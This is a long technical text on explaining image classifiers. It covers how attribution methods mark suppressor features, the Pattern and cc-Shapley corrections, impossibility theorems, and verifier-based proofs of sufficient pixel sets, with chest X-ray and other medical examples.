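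Integrated gradients multiplies the same weight by the distance from the baseline, so the shoulder scores zero only if it is exactly as bright in the image as in the baseline. LIME fits a linear model to a classifier that is already linear, so it recovers roughly the same weights up to a common factor. For this result, Wilming and colleagues rely on a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that covers the case where LIME makes its altered copies of the image by adding Gaussian noise.

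A counterfactual explanation for a linear model follows the weight vector, which is the shortest path to the decision boundary. For this patient, the nearest image on the boundary is about $(1.51, 1.49)$, reached by darkening the lung by 0.49 and brightening the shoulder by 0.49. These changes do alter the classifier's output, but a reader who took them as a statement about pneumonia would conclude that a pale shoulder protects against the disease.

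For Shapley values the result depends on the *value function*, which fixes what a set of known features is worth. In the interventional version the shoulder again scores −0.71. In the observational version, someone who knows only the shoulder's brightness should expect a score of zero, because the brightness it predicts for the lung cancels its own negative weight. The shoulder still gets credit for joining a lung whose brightness is already known:

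$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0 - 0\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - E[f \mid x_1]\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.69 - 0.95\big] \approx -0.13$$

This value is smaller in magnitude than −0.71 but not zero, and it also depends on lung brightness. A patient with the same lung brightness and an average shoulder ($x_2 = 0$) would get $+0.23$ for the shoulder, whereas the interventional version would give zero.

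A different value function measures how much of the label's variance a linear model explains. If one trains a new model for every set of features, adding the shoulder to the lung raises the explained share from 0.56 to 0.78, and the shoulder's score is half of that gain. Wilming and colleagues also consider a shortcut that reuses the full model and multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the label. The shoulder's correlation is zero, so its score is zero. Shapley values therefore don't always violate the SAP, though the two versions that people usually apply to image classifiers do.

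| Method | Lung patch | Shoulder patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME with Gaussian noise (up to a common factor) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Relevance propagation ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, average image as baseline | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, observational | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Counterfactual (change needed to reach the boundary) | −0.49 | +0.49 |

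A few methods in the same analysis do give the shoulder an attribution of zero. One of them, the M-plot, shows the average output among patients who share a value of $x_2$, and in Example A this average is always zero. The methods that succeed all use the correlations in the training data, while most of those that fail use only the classifier and the image. Observational Shapley values use the correlations but still fail.

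These proofs show that the methods lack the SAP in general, but not how often a heatmap of a deep network marks suppressors in practice, which researchers have studied with artificial images. Real suppressors are also rarely completely unassociated with the disease. If severely ill patients tended to hunch their shoulders, the shoulder patch would have a faint association with pneumonia, and the SAP would permit a score of any size for it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the right score in such a case is unclear.

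### The objection that the classifier does depend on the shoulder

A defender of gradients or Shapley values can reply that a heatmap should highlight the shoulder because it affects the diagnosis. If the shoulder were one unit brighter and the lung stayed the same, the classifier's score for this patient would fall from 0.69 to −0.02 and the diagnosis would change. A heatmap that left the shoulder blank would not show this effect.

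The reply is correct as a statement about the function $f$, and nobody in the debate denies it. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence the classifier's decision from features statistically related to the label. In Example A, both patches influence the decision, but only the lung is related to the label. They argue that a method should highlight only features related to the label, because people read "important" that way. In their example, a model corrects a blood marker for the patient's sex, as the earlier model corrected blood pressure for age. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the decision may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

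Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In Example B, whenever $X_2$ is one unit higher in a real patient, $X_1$ is one unit lower for the same label, so the output does not change. The output changes only if someone edits $X_2$ and holds $X_1$ fixed, which never happens in the data. This matters for protected attributes such as sex or race, because a high score does not show whether the model discriminates by the attribute or removes the attribute's influence from some other measurement.

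No analysis of the classifier and image alone can determine whether a patch is informative. In a hypothetical second hospital, the two patches have independent noise with a variance of 1, and pneumonia raises the first patch by 0.70 and lowers the second by 0.71. The best classifier there has exactly the weights of Example A, but the second patch is now informative. A method that receives only the classifier and the image must return the same scores for the same image in both hospitals. If it gives the second patch a score of zero, it misses real evidence in the second hospital. Any other score violates the SAP in Example A.

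The objection still somewhat weakens the claim by Haufe and colleagues that debugging requires the SAP. Suppose the classifier of Example A moves to a hospital whose software adjusts the brightness of each body region separately, so that the noise in the two patches is no longer correlated. Subtracting the shoulder now adds noise, and accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that the lung alone would give. An engineer looking for the cause needs to know that the classifier depends on the shoulder, but a heatmap with the SAP would be blank there.

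Haufe and colleagues could answer that the engineer also needs to know why the classifier depends on the shoulder. Restoring the old preprocessing may fix a suppressor that has stopped working, but fixing a shortcut requires changing the training data. One number per pixel can't convey both a feature's influence and its relation to the disease, though two clearly labelled maps could.

### Pattern

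The repair that Haufe and his co-workers proposed in 2014, called Pattern, keeps the classifier and changes how one reads its weights. It scores each feature by the covariance between that feature and the classifier's output. For a linear classifier, this means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$e = \mathrm{Cov}(x, x)\,w, \qquad e_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\, w^\top x)$$

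The shoulder's score in Example A is

$$e_2 = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2) + w_2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) = \alpha\,c\,s_1 s_2 - \alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

With the numbers above, the two terms are 0.356 and −0.356, so the shoulder scores 0. This is because the best linear classifier removes the exposure noise from its output, which leaves nothing for the shoulder to correlate with. The lung scores 0.91. Wilming and colleagues' formula gives the lung 0.20 because it omits the part of the lung's variance that comes from the disease, but it also gives the shoulder 0. The scores are proportional to $a = (1, 0)$, the pattern that pneumonia adds to the image, which gives the method its name.

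The proof requires the classifier to have the optimal weights. A worse classifier might ignore the shoulder and return $f(x) = x_1$. Its output still contains the exposure noise, so Pattern scores the shoulder at $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, x_1) = 0.51$. This violates the SAP, because the shoulder is independent of the label, and the Dummy axiom, because the classifier ignores the shoulder. Regularisation, a common training technique that pulls weights towards zero, could cause a milder version of this problem. With weights of 0.70 and −0.50, the shoulder scores about 0.10. A non-zero Pattern score is therefore ambiguous for a developer, because it can come from a real association with the disease or from noise that the classifier failed to remove.

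Pattern also returns a single map for the whole dataset, and the proof covers only linear classifiers, so Pattern alone is not enough to explain a deep network's result for one patient.

### PatternLocal and PatternGAM

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the same idea in the neighbourhood of one image. Their method, PatternLocal, begins with a linear approximation of the classifier around the image $x_\star$, such as the one LIME fits, with weights $w$. It then takes the training images, gives more weight to those that resemble $x_\star$, and measures how each feature varies with the output of the linear approximation:

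$$e = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi\big[h(x),\, \tilde y\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y] + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde y = w^\top h(x)$$

The function $h$ reduces an image to a manageable list of features, such as one value per patch. The subscript $\Pi$ gives similar images more weight, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few images are similar. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the disease rather than the classifier.

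They illustrate the method with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The third feature is a suppressor, since it reveals only the disturbance $d$. The ideal classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$. Its gradient differs from image to image but always satisfies $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$. The covariances of $x_3$ with the three features are $\sigma_d^2$, $-\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of $d$, so

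$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, \tilde y) = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0$$

LIME and the gradient generally give $x_3$ a score, while PatternLocal gives it zero.

This argument has a gap because it uses the covariances of the whole dataset, whereas PatternLocal calculates them among images close to $x_\star$, which changes them. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a variance of 1, the closeness weighting is a Gaussian of width 1, and the local weights are $(1, 0, -1)$, then the PatternLocal scores are proportional to $(5, 1, -2)$. The suppressor's score is 40% of the first feature's in magnitude. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the weights of the linear approximation, and the correction disappears. The proof therefore holds only approximately, and only for a wide neighbourhood, where the method is least local. In the paper's simulation, the suppressor scores were close to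 zero on average, so the correction can work well with suitable settings.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images containing simple shapes. It generally located the shapes more accurately than other attribution methods, but simple edge detectors did as well or better in one condition, where the shapes moved around in smooth noise. A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions and measured the earth mover's distance, which is how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. PatternLocal scored 0.166, hardly better than LIME (0.171) and clearly worse than integrated gradients (0.101).

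The order changed when the researchers counted only regions with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1. PatternLocal then scored 0.102, against 0.166 for integrated gradients and 0.196 for LIME. Even with this threshold, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, although the figure for integrated gradients varied greatly between scans. The case for PatternLocal on medical images therefore depends on both the threshold and the measure. The researchers also tuned its settings against the known positions of the lesions, which a hospital doesn't have for its patients. The method also needs representative training images that line up with one another, which is more realistic for brain scans than for photographs.

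Clark, Wilming and others introduced PatternGAM for generalised additive models in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025). These models add up a separate curve for each feature, and many people consider them easy to interpret because one can plot the curves. But the curves, like linear weights, can include a correction for a suppressor. According to Haufe and colleagues, PatternGAM and PatternLocal have the SAP "under well-defined conditions" and have done better than other methods on non-linear test data. *cc-Shapley* describes the common remedy as relating each feature to the target by itself, which brings back the problem of features that are informative only together.

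### cc-Shapley

The cc-Shapley method, by Martin and Haufe, tries to keep combinations of features without rewarding suppressors. Its main example is a blood test. A doctor wants to know whether a patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$, which applies to 15% of patients), but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$ (in grams, say), on diabetes, and on noise $U$:

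$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes, but it does affect how the doctor should interpret the reading. With a reading of 130 and no information about breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 18%. It rises to 97% if the patient ate only 30 grams, because breakfast can't account for the reading, and drops to 0.2% if the patient ate 90 grams. Ordinary observational Shapley values give breakfast a score of $+0.40$ in the light eater and $-0.09$ in the heavy eater. Someone could mistake these scores for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

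In the terms of causal inference, $G$ is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes. Learning the value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Martin and Haufe treat this collider bias and suppression as the same phenomenon. Their remedy is to stop treating the other features as observations and to imagine setting them by intervention. The importance of feature $X_j$ in the context of a set $S$ of other features becomes

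$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E\big[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\big] - E\big[Y \mid do(S)\big]$$

where $do(S)$ means that someone forces the features in $S$ to their values and so cuts them off from their usual causes. The cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over all sets $S$, with the same weights as an ordinary Shapley value.

If a doctor forced the patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and knowing about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. Breakfast therefore scores zero. Forcing the patient to eat 30 grams would leave the link between diabetes and glucose intact and make the reading easier to interpret. For the light eater, glucose keeps its ordinary Shapley value of 0.42. Unlike the two ordinary values (0.42 and 0.40), these scores don't add up to the change in probability from 15% to 97%, so the method gives up completeness.

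The proof that cc-Shapley values have the SAP relies on the fact that two variables in a causal diagram can be associated only if an open path of arrows connects them. Observing a collider can open a closed path, but an intervention only deletes arrows, so it can't open a path. If no open path connects a feature to the label before an intervention, none will afterward, and every term in the average is zero. The proof assumes that the diagram is correct, that it includes all common causes, and that variables that are independent in the data have no open path between them in the diagram.

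Causal knowledge alone isn't enough to get this result. An earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature itself as well as on its context. In the glucose example, it gives both features zero because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. Most findings in medical images are effects of a disease, not causes, so do-Shapley would miss nearly everything a radiologist looks for.

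Martin and Haufe tested their measure, cc-Shapley, on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They compared the coefficient of one feature by itself with its coefficient in the context of a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal diagrams from the data, which is possible for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise but not in general. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one. In real measurements of proteins in cells, one protein by itself had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained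 positive. This result agrees with the theory, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data.

Image classifiers are a harder case because a causal diagram needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in another. The calculation also requires two fitted models for every feature in every context. With eight features, each feature has 128 contexts, and a chest X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels.

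Even with named regions instead of pixels, cc-Shapley values depend heavily on the diagram. In the exposure example, brightening the shoulder by hand doesn't brighten the lung, and the edited shoulder no longer reveals the exposure. The lung's cc-Shapley value is then only what the lung reveals by itself. The same happens with the mirrored X-rays from the previous section, where the side marker and the position of the heart are informative only together. A marker moved by hand gives no information about whether the image is mirrored, so both features would score zero unless the diagram included mirroring as a separate feature.

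Martin and Haufe also define importance in terms of the best possible prediction of the label, not any particular classifier. The scores would therefore be the same for a classifier that relies on the lungs and one that relies only on a scanner marker. An auditor would still need a separate explanation of the classifier.

### Axioms and an impossibility theorem

The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues applies when an image and a baseline differ in a single feature and the classifier scores them differently. It requires a non-zero attribution for that feature, which contradicts the SAP whenever the feature is a suppressor. In Example A, a baseline of $(2, 0)$ and an image of $(2, 1)$ differ only in the shoulder, and the classifier's scores for them are 1.41 and 0.69. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for the shoulder and the SAP requires zero, so no method can satisfy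 both. This is a minimal example of the dispute about faithfulness. A developer's claim that a method satisfies sensitivity therefore implies that the method will mark suppressors.

A different kind of limit applies even to people who care only about the classifier. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a classifier behaves. A method is linear, roughly, if its scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients and the common forms of Shapley values are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires the classifier to come from a reasonably flexible family of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

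Two functions of a single feature show how this can happen. Let $t$ be the brightness of one pixel, with a baseline of 0 and an image value of 1. One classifier score is $f(t) = t$. The other rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$ and then falls back to 1:

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{for } t \le 0.5 \\ 2 - t & \text{for } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1. The slope of $g$ is 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, so the score is again $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 1$. Any complete method would give the same scores, because with a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, which is 1 for both functions.

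Suppose a radiologist asks whether the pneumonia score would go up if this pixel were slightly brighter. At $t = 1.1$, the score is 1.1 from $f$ and 0.9 from $g$, whose line continues past 1, so the correct answer is "up" for $f$ and "down" for $g$. Because the heatmaps are identical, anyone who answers from the heatmap alone must say "up" with the same probability $p$ for both classifiers. They are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. The average is one half for any $p$, the same as a coin toss.

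In both cases, the attribution correctly measures how much the score changed between the baseline and the image, but the radiologist asked about something else. Extra knowledge about the classifier can make it possible to answer the radiologist's question from the attribution. If the radiologist knew that the score never falls as the pixel gets brighter, $g$ would be impossible and a positive attribution would rule out a fall. For a linear classifier, dividing the attribution by the distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. A deep network isn't guaranteed to have either property.

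The plain gradient separates the two functions, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it fails on other questions. For example, it is zero at the image for the function that levels off before reaching it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the classifier on inputs that answer it directly. The radiologist could brighten the pixel and read off the new score. This works for any classifier and needs no theory of attribution, but each run covers only one altered image. Showing that the answer stays the same for every brightness in a range, or for every combination of values that thousands of pixels might take, requires a proof.

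## Finding pixel regions that provably fix the classifier's answer

A neural-network verifier is software that tries to prove that a network gives the same class to every image in an allowed set. Researchers have used verifiers to find sufficient pixel sets. If the pixels in a sufficient set keep their values, the classifier's answer stays the same however the rest of the image changes. This claim is definite enough to prove or refute because it specifies which pixels are fixed and which may vary, without scoring them.

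### Sufficient, minimal and contrastive sets

A set $S$ is sufficient, as defined earlier, if every allowed image that agrees with the original on $S$ gets the same class. The allowed images form the perturbation set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, experiment with a perturbation set that contains every image whose pixels all lie within $\varepsilon$ of their original values. Other researchers let the free pixels take any value, which amounts to $\varepsilon = 1$ if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The whole image is always sufficient because nothing is left to vary, so a useful set also has to be minimal. This means that freeing any single pixel of $S$ would break the guarantee:

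$$\text{for every } i \in S:\quad S \setminus \{i\} \text{ is not sufficient}$$

A simple classifier might take three pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and answer "white" if at least two are white. For the image $(1,1,1)$, no single pixel is sufficient, because the other two could both turn black. Any two pixels are sufficient, because they form a majority whatever the third pixel's value. The image therefore has three minimal explanations: $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. The three pixels have identical roles, but a reader who sees only $\{1,2\}$ could wrongly conclude that pixel 3 doesn't matter.

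The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose the pixels can be any shade of grey between 0 and 1, and the answer is "white" if they add up to more than 1.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, two pixels still have to stay fixed. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, every free pixel is at least 0.4, so fixing one pixel guarantees a total of at least 1.8. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the total can't fall below 1.8 even if all three pixels vary, so the empty set is sufficient. A set can therefore be small either because a few pixels contain the evidence or because the proof covered only very small changes.

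A set of pixels is *contrastive* if changing them can change the class while all other pixels keep their original values. In the black-and-white example, the minimal contrastive sets are again the three pairs, because turning any two pixels black changes the majority. Every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every contrastive set. If they shared none, changing the contrastive set could change the class while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set.

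Sufficient and contrastive sets can be quite different on an X-ray that has both a scanner marker and an opacity. The earlier classifier answers "pneumonia" if either is present, so the pixels of either one are sufficient by themselves. A contrastive set needs pixels from both, because erasing only one doesn't change the answer.

### One query per pixel

The usual way to find a minimal set is a deletion algorithm:

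1. Start with $S$ as the whole image.
2. Choose a pixel $i$ and ask the verifier whether $S \setminus \{i\}$ is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove $i$ from $S$. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep $i$.
4. Repeat until every pixel has had its turn, and return $S$.

For the image $(1,1,1)$, the algorithm first tries to free pixel 1. Pixels 2 and 3 already form a majority, so pixel 1 can be freed. It then tries to free pixel 2, which would leave only pixel 3 fixed. The image $(0,0,1)$ is a counterexample, so pixel 2 stays fixed. Freeing pixel 3 fails because of $(0,1,0)$, and the result is $\{2,3\}$. One pass is enough because later steps only free more pixels, so any earlier counterexample remains an allowed image.

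If the algorithm had started with pixel 3, it would have returned $\{1,2\}$. The order also affects the result on real images. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) ran the algorithm on handwritten digits, going from the top left corner to the bottom right. (Abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the class, to facts that would entail it, here the pixel values.) The resulting sets covered the bottom of the image and left the top free, because the algorithm could free the early pixels while most of the others were still fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues consider these sets logically correct but concede that they give users no reasonable hint about the classification. The algorithm returned different sets when it started with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones.

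### What a verifier does with a query

Ignatiev and colleagues answer each query exactly by translating the network into constraints. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and return the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a neuron with inputs $x$, weights $w$, constant $b$ and output $y$, the constraints are

$$w^\top x + b = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0,\; s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \Rightarrow y = 0, \qquad z = 0 \Rightarrow s = 0$$

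Here $z$ is a switch that is 1 when the neuron is off and 0 when it is on, and $s$ is the negative part of the total. A solver then looks for an image that keeps the fixed pixels, satisfies the constraints of every neuron and gets a different class. If no such image exists, the set is sufficient. The switches make this search hard, since even 20 neurons have about a million on-off patterns.

Newer verifiers are designed to avoid most of these patterns. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses one that calculates a lower bound on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the lower bound is positive, no allowed image can change the class. The simplest way to get such a bound is to pass a range of values through the network, layer by layer, instead of a single value.

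Suppose that a pixel $t$ can vary between 0 and 1, and that the margin is

$$m = 1.5 - \max(0,\, 2t - 1) - \max(0,\, 1 - 2t)$$

Each of the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, and the verifier can't yet conclude anything. The bound is too low because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, although the first equals 1 only when the pixel is white and the second only when it is black. The verifier therefore *branches*, treating the two states of a neuron as separate cases. If $2t - 1$ is positive or zero, the second term vanishes, and if it is negative, the first term vanishes. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the pixel can vary freely.

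If the bounds in a case are still inconclusive, the verifier branches on another neuron. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards images with a smaller margin. A query can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. After a timeout, the deletion algorithm has to keep the pixel it was testing, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

Timeouts are common because verification queries for neural networks are NP-complete, as Bassan and colleagues note. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but every known general method for finding one or ruling it out can take exponentially long. Finding a minimal set requires one such query per pixel. Finding the smallest of all sufficient sets is even harder, because that problem is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most computer scientists believe to be larger than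 NP.

Ignatiev and colleagues look for the smallest set by collecting contrastive sets, each made up of the pixels that a counterexample changes. The next candidate is the smallest set that shares a pixel with every contrastive set found so far. In the three-pixel example, the empty set and each single pixel fail, and the fifth query proves a pair sufficient. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features per patient, the smallest sets had 7.1 features on average, against 8.1 for sets that were merely minimal, and took nearly seven times as long to find. For images of handwritten digits, the method found no smallest set within an hour, so minimal sets seem more practical.

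### Smaller networks in place of large ones

The digit images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The classifiers that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two digits apart. Explaining an image took 53 seconds on average, and 64% of the pixels remained in the set. In 2023 Wu and colleagues published VeriX, which tries to free the pixels one by one, starting with those to which the network is least sensitive, but allows only changes within $\varepsilon$. Its successor, VeriX+, tests whole groups of pixels at a time. According to De Palma and colleagues, such systems can find provably minimal sets only for networks of up to 20 to 60 ReLUs.

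Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by running most of them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and replace their contribution with a range that covers every value it could take. The merged network returns a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class lies entirely above the others, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

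In a toy example, a network has three inputs. With two of them fixed, the merged network gives the predicted class a score between 31 and 59 and its rival a score between 12 and 28. The predicted class always scores higher, so the two inputs are sufficient. With only one input fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The algorithm then undoes part of the merging, and the ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the one input is sufficient. In practice, the algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% whenever the check is inconclusive. If it finds a counterexample on the merged network, it runs the original network on that image to check whether the class really changes.

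The researchers tested this on MNIST, on small colour photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, and on German traffic signs from GTSRB. They stopped each run at a time limit and counted the pixels still in the set:

| Images | Pixels | $\varepsilon$ | Time limit | Left in the set, original network | Left in the set, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.01 | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
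| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.01 | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Without a time limit, both procedures arrive at the same set, but merging reduced the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, where processing a traffic sign still took nearly three hours.

The values of $\varepsilon$ are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so the only ordinary image in the CIFAR-10 perturbation set is the original. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 because they found the network "not very robust". The proofs cover only changes too small for a clinician to see, so they fall far short of showing that the other pixels are irrelevant.

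Even by this lenient standard, methods without a verifier did badly. Anchors and SIS also look for sufficient sets, but they check only a sample of altered images. Out of 100 images from each collection, the sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the traffic signs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors was designed only to find sets that nearly fix the answer, but a developer still can't treat a set as sufficient just because sampling found no exception.

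### Undecided pixels

De Palma and colleagues keep the original network and try to use fewer queries. Their algorithm, FaVeX, first tests whether it can free a large group of pixels at once. If the query fails, it halves the group, and after the first failure on a single pixel it tests the remaining pixels one by one. It also reuses branches from earlier queries. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search and changes only the newly freed pixels.

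On MNIST, with a network of 20 ReLUs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, freeing pixels one by one as in VeriX took 183 seconds per image. Group testing as in VeriX+ took 65 seconds, and FaVeX took 21. All three used the same verifier and pixel order, and they left an average of 71 pixels in the set. The pixel order affected the size of the set much more than the search method did. On traffic signs, with the same network and $\varepsilon$ for both orders, the VeriX order left 737 of 1,024 pixels and one of the FaVeX orders left 352.

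The largest network tested has seven layers and about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the standard procedure took four hours per digit and left 452 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. It kept all 452 because the verifier timed out without finding a counterexample. The set is provably sufficient, but nobody knows whether any of its pixels are necessary.

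De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a definition that accounts for timeouts by sorting the pixels into those the verifier has proved free, those with a counterexample and those it couldn't decide. Later queries let the undecided pixels vary as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the large network this cut the time to 74 minutes. The set grew slightly to 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided. These are averages over only three images.

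In this scheme, the classifier's answer doesn't necessarily require a pixel that has a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues give an example using a small network trained on nine measurements per patient from a breast cancer dataset. Under the standard definition, the verifier timed out on measurement 7, kept it fixed and then proved that measurement 8 could vary as long as 6, 7 and 9 stayed fixed. Under the new definition, measurement 7 was free to vary, and the verifier found a counterexample for measurement 8. The new definition therefore classes measurement 8 among the most important ones, despite the earlier proof.

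Smaller sets may also reflect a more robust network. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the 20-ReLU network for traffic signs with one of 100 ReLUs, the average set shrank from 352 to 287 pixels, even though they had doubled $\varepsilon$. If no allowed change could alter a network's answer, the set would be empty for every image, so the size of the set is not a reliable measure of how focused the classifier is.

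### ReX

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, can explain much larger networks because they ask for less. Their tool, ReX, draws on *actual causality*, a theory of what it means for one particular event to cause another. It hides pixels by replacing them with a preset masking value $m$. A set $S$ explains the class if it is a minimal set for which

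$$\mathrm{class}\big(f(x_S;\, m_{\bar S})\big) = \mathrm{class}\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $(x_S; m_{\bar S})$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ hidden. This condition concerns a single altered image, so checking it takes one run of the classifier and no verifier.

The result depends on the masking value. With a black mask, the three-pixel classifier has the same three explanations as before. With a white mask, the fully hidden image is $(1,1,1)$, and the explanation is the empty set. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this happens whenever a fully masked image gets the original class. A pneumonia classifier would probably answer "no pneumonia" for a black rectangle, and ReX with a black mask would then return an empty explanation for every healthy patient. A verifier handles this case better because its proof covers the full range of pixel values. If a classifier answers "no pneumonia"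 because a corner of the X-ray has no scanner marker, the proof has to fix pixels in that corner, since otherwise a marker could appear there.

Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable under this definition too, so ReX approximates one. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on masked copies that show different combinations of them. A rectangle that preserves the class by itself gets a responsibility of 1, and if two rectangles are necessary, each gets one half. ReX keeps cutting the responsible rectangles until they contain fewer than ten pixels. It repeats the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results to rank the pixels. Finally, it uncovers pixels from the top of the ranking until the original class returns.

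ReX doesn't go back to remove pixels that turned out to be unnecessary, so the set may be larger than it has to be. The number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and an explanation took about six seconds. Across four collections of photographs, the sets covered an average of 3% to 4% of the image for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNext, and 14% to 22% for a vision transformer.

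ReX sets are much smaller than the verified ones, presumably in part because they have to preserve the classifier's answer under only one change to the rest of the image. A verified set stays sufficient when more pixels are added to it, but a ReX set may not, because uncovering a few more pixels may reveal evidence for another class.

Chockler and colleagues also pasted patches onto photographs in places where the patches didn't change the classifier's answer, and measured how much of each explanation avoided the patch. On ResNet50, ReX scored 97%. Pixel sets derived from a common approximation of Shapley values scored 92% even though they covered two thirds of the image, so a high score is only weak evidence that an explanation is precise.

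ReX has also been tested on brain MRI scans. Chockler and colleagues report that in a study by Blake and colleagues (2025), ReX, which divides images at random, performed well compared with other tools, while LIME did poorly because the patches it started from had no medical meaning. A ReX explanation shows that the classifier gives the same answer for one masked copy of a scan, but does not prove that the answer would stay the same if the hidden pixels took other values.

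### From 784 pixels to 50,176

The verifier experiments use image classifiers that recognise digits, traffic signs and small photographs. The medical data in the same papers are tables with few features, such as the nine measurements in the breast cancer example or the 19 features per patient in a hepatitis dataset. Ignatiev and colleagues needed well under a second for a typical hepatitis patient and kept 11 of the 19 features in the set that fixes the classifier's answer.

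A 224 × 224 chest X-ray, the size CheXNet uses, has 50,176 pixels, 64 times as many as an MNIST digit. FaVeX took 74 minutes per digit on its largest network. At the same rate per pixel, an X-ray would take more than three days. If every query reached the 60-second limit, the computation would take five weeks and leave every pixel in the set.

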